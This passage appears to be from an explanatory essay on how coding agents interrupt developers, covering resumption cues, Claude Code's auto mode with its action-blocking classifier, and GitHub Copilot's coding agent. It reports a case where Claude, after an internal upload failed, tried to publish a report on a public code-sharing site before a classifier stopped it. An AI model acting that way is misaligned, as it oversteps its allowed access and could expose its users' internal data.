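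The last part of the message helps her return to her own code. Automatic cues worked better than notes in DeLine and Parnin's experiment, and the same cues could help a developer who leaves her code for an agent. The tool has to save the cue before it shows the agent's question, because afterward it can record only what she did for the agent. It could also warn her a few seconds ahead, since even a three-second delay before an interruption helped people resume faster in laboratory experiments. The cue may save little time on a quick permission request, where reading it could take longer than answering.

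### Claude Code and GitHub's coding agent

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have run in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another default.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, except those broad enough to permit any code. A classifier then checks the action and blocks it if it looks irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's environment. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier also receives the state of the project's version history so it can assess what would be lost. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three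 actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

Anthropic describes a case from its own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do. The question came when her judgment mattered, and she didn't have to approve each of the harmless steps before it.

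Anthropic also reports that teams and companies using auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests. But early adopters may already have been heavier users, and more pull requests mean more review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

GitHub's Copilot coding agent relies less on people approving individual steps. Osmani describes how it opens a draft pull request, works in the background and then requests a review. According to Salerno and colleagues, it can save changes to its own branch, a separate line of work, but can't push them directly to the main one. Most of its mistakes in the code are therefore easy to discard, and an agent can reasonably go ahead without asking when that is the case.

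The developer gets one request at the end instead of many along the way, but it is the kind that takes the most work to get oriented. Nothing prompts her to look early, when a mistake would be easiest to correct. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts and ask questions as it works, which can catch a mistake sooner but interrupts her more often.

GitHub's agent and the version of Claude Code that runs on a schedule don't appear to time their messages to suit the developer. Both can message someone who isn't using the tool, but Bui and Evangelopoulos found nothing in the documentation about either one estimating how disruptive an interruption would be or learning from how the developer responds. A developer who wants batched messages or quiet periods has to arrange them herself, for instance by muting notifications and checking her agents every 20 minutes.
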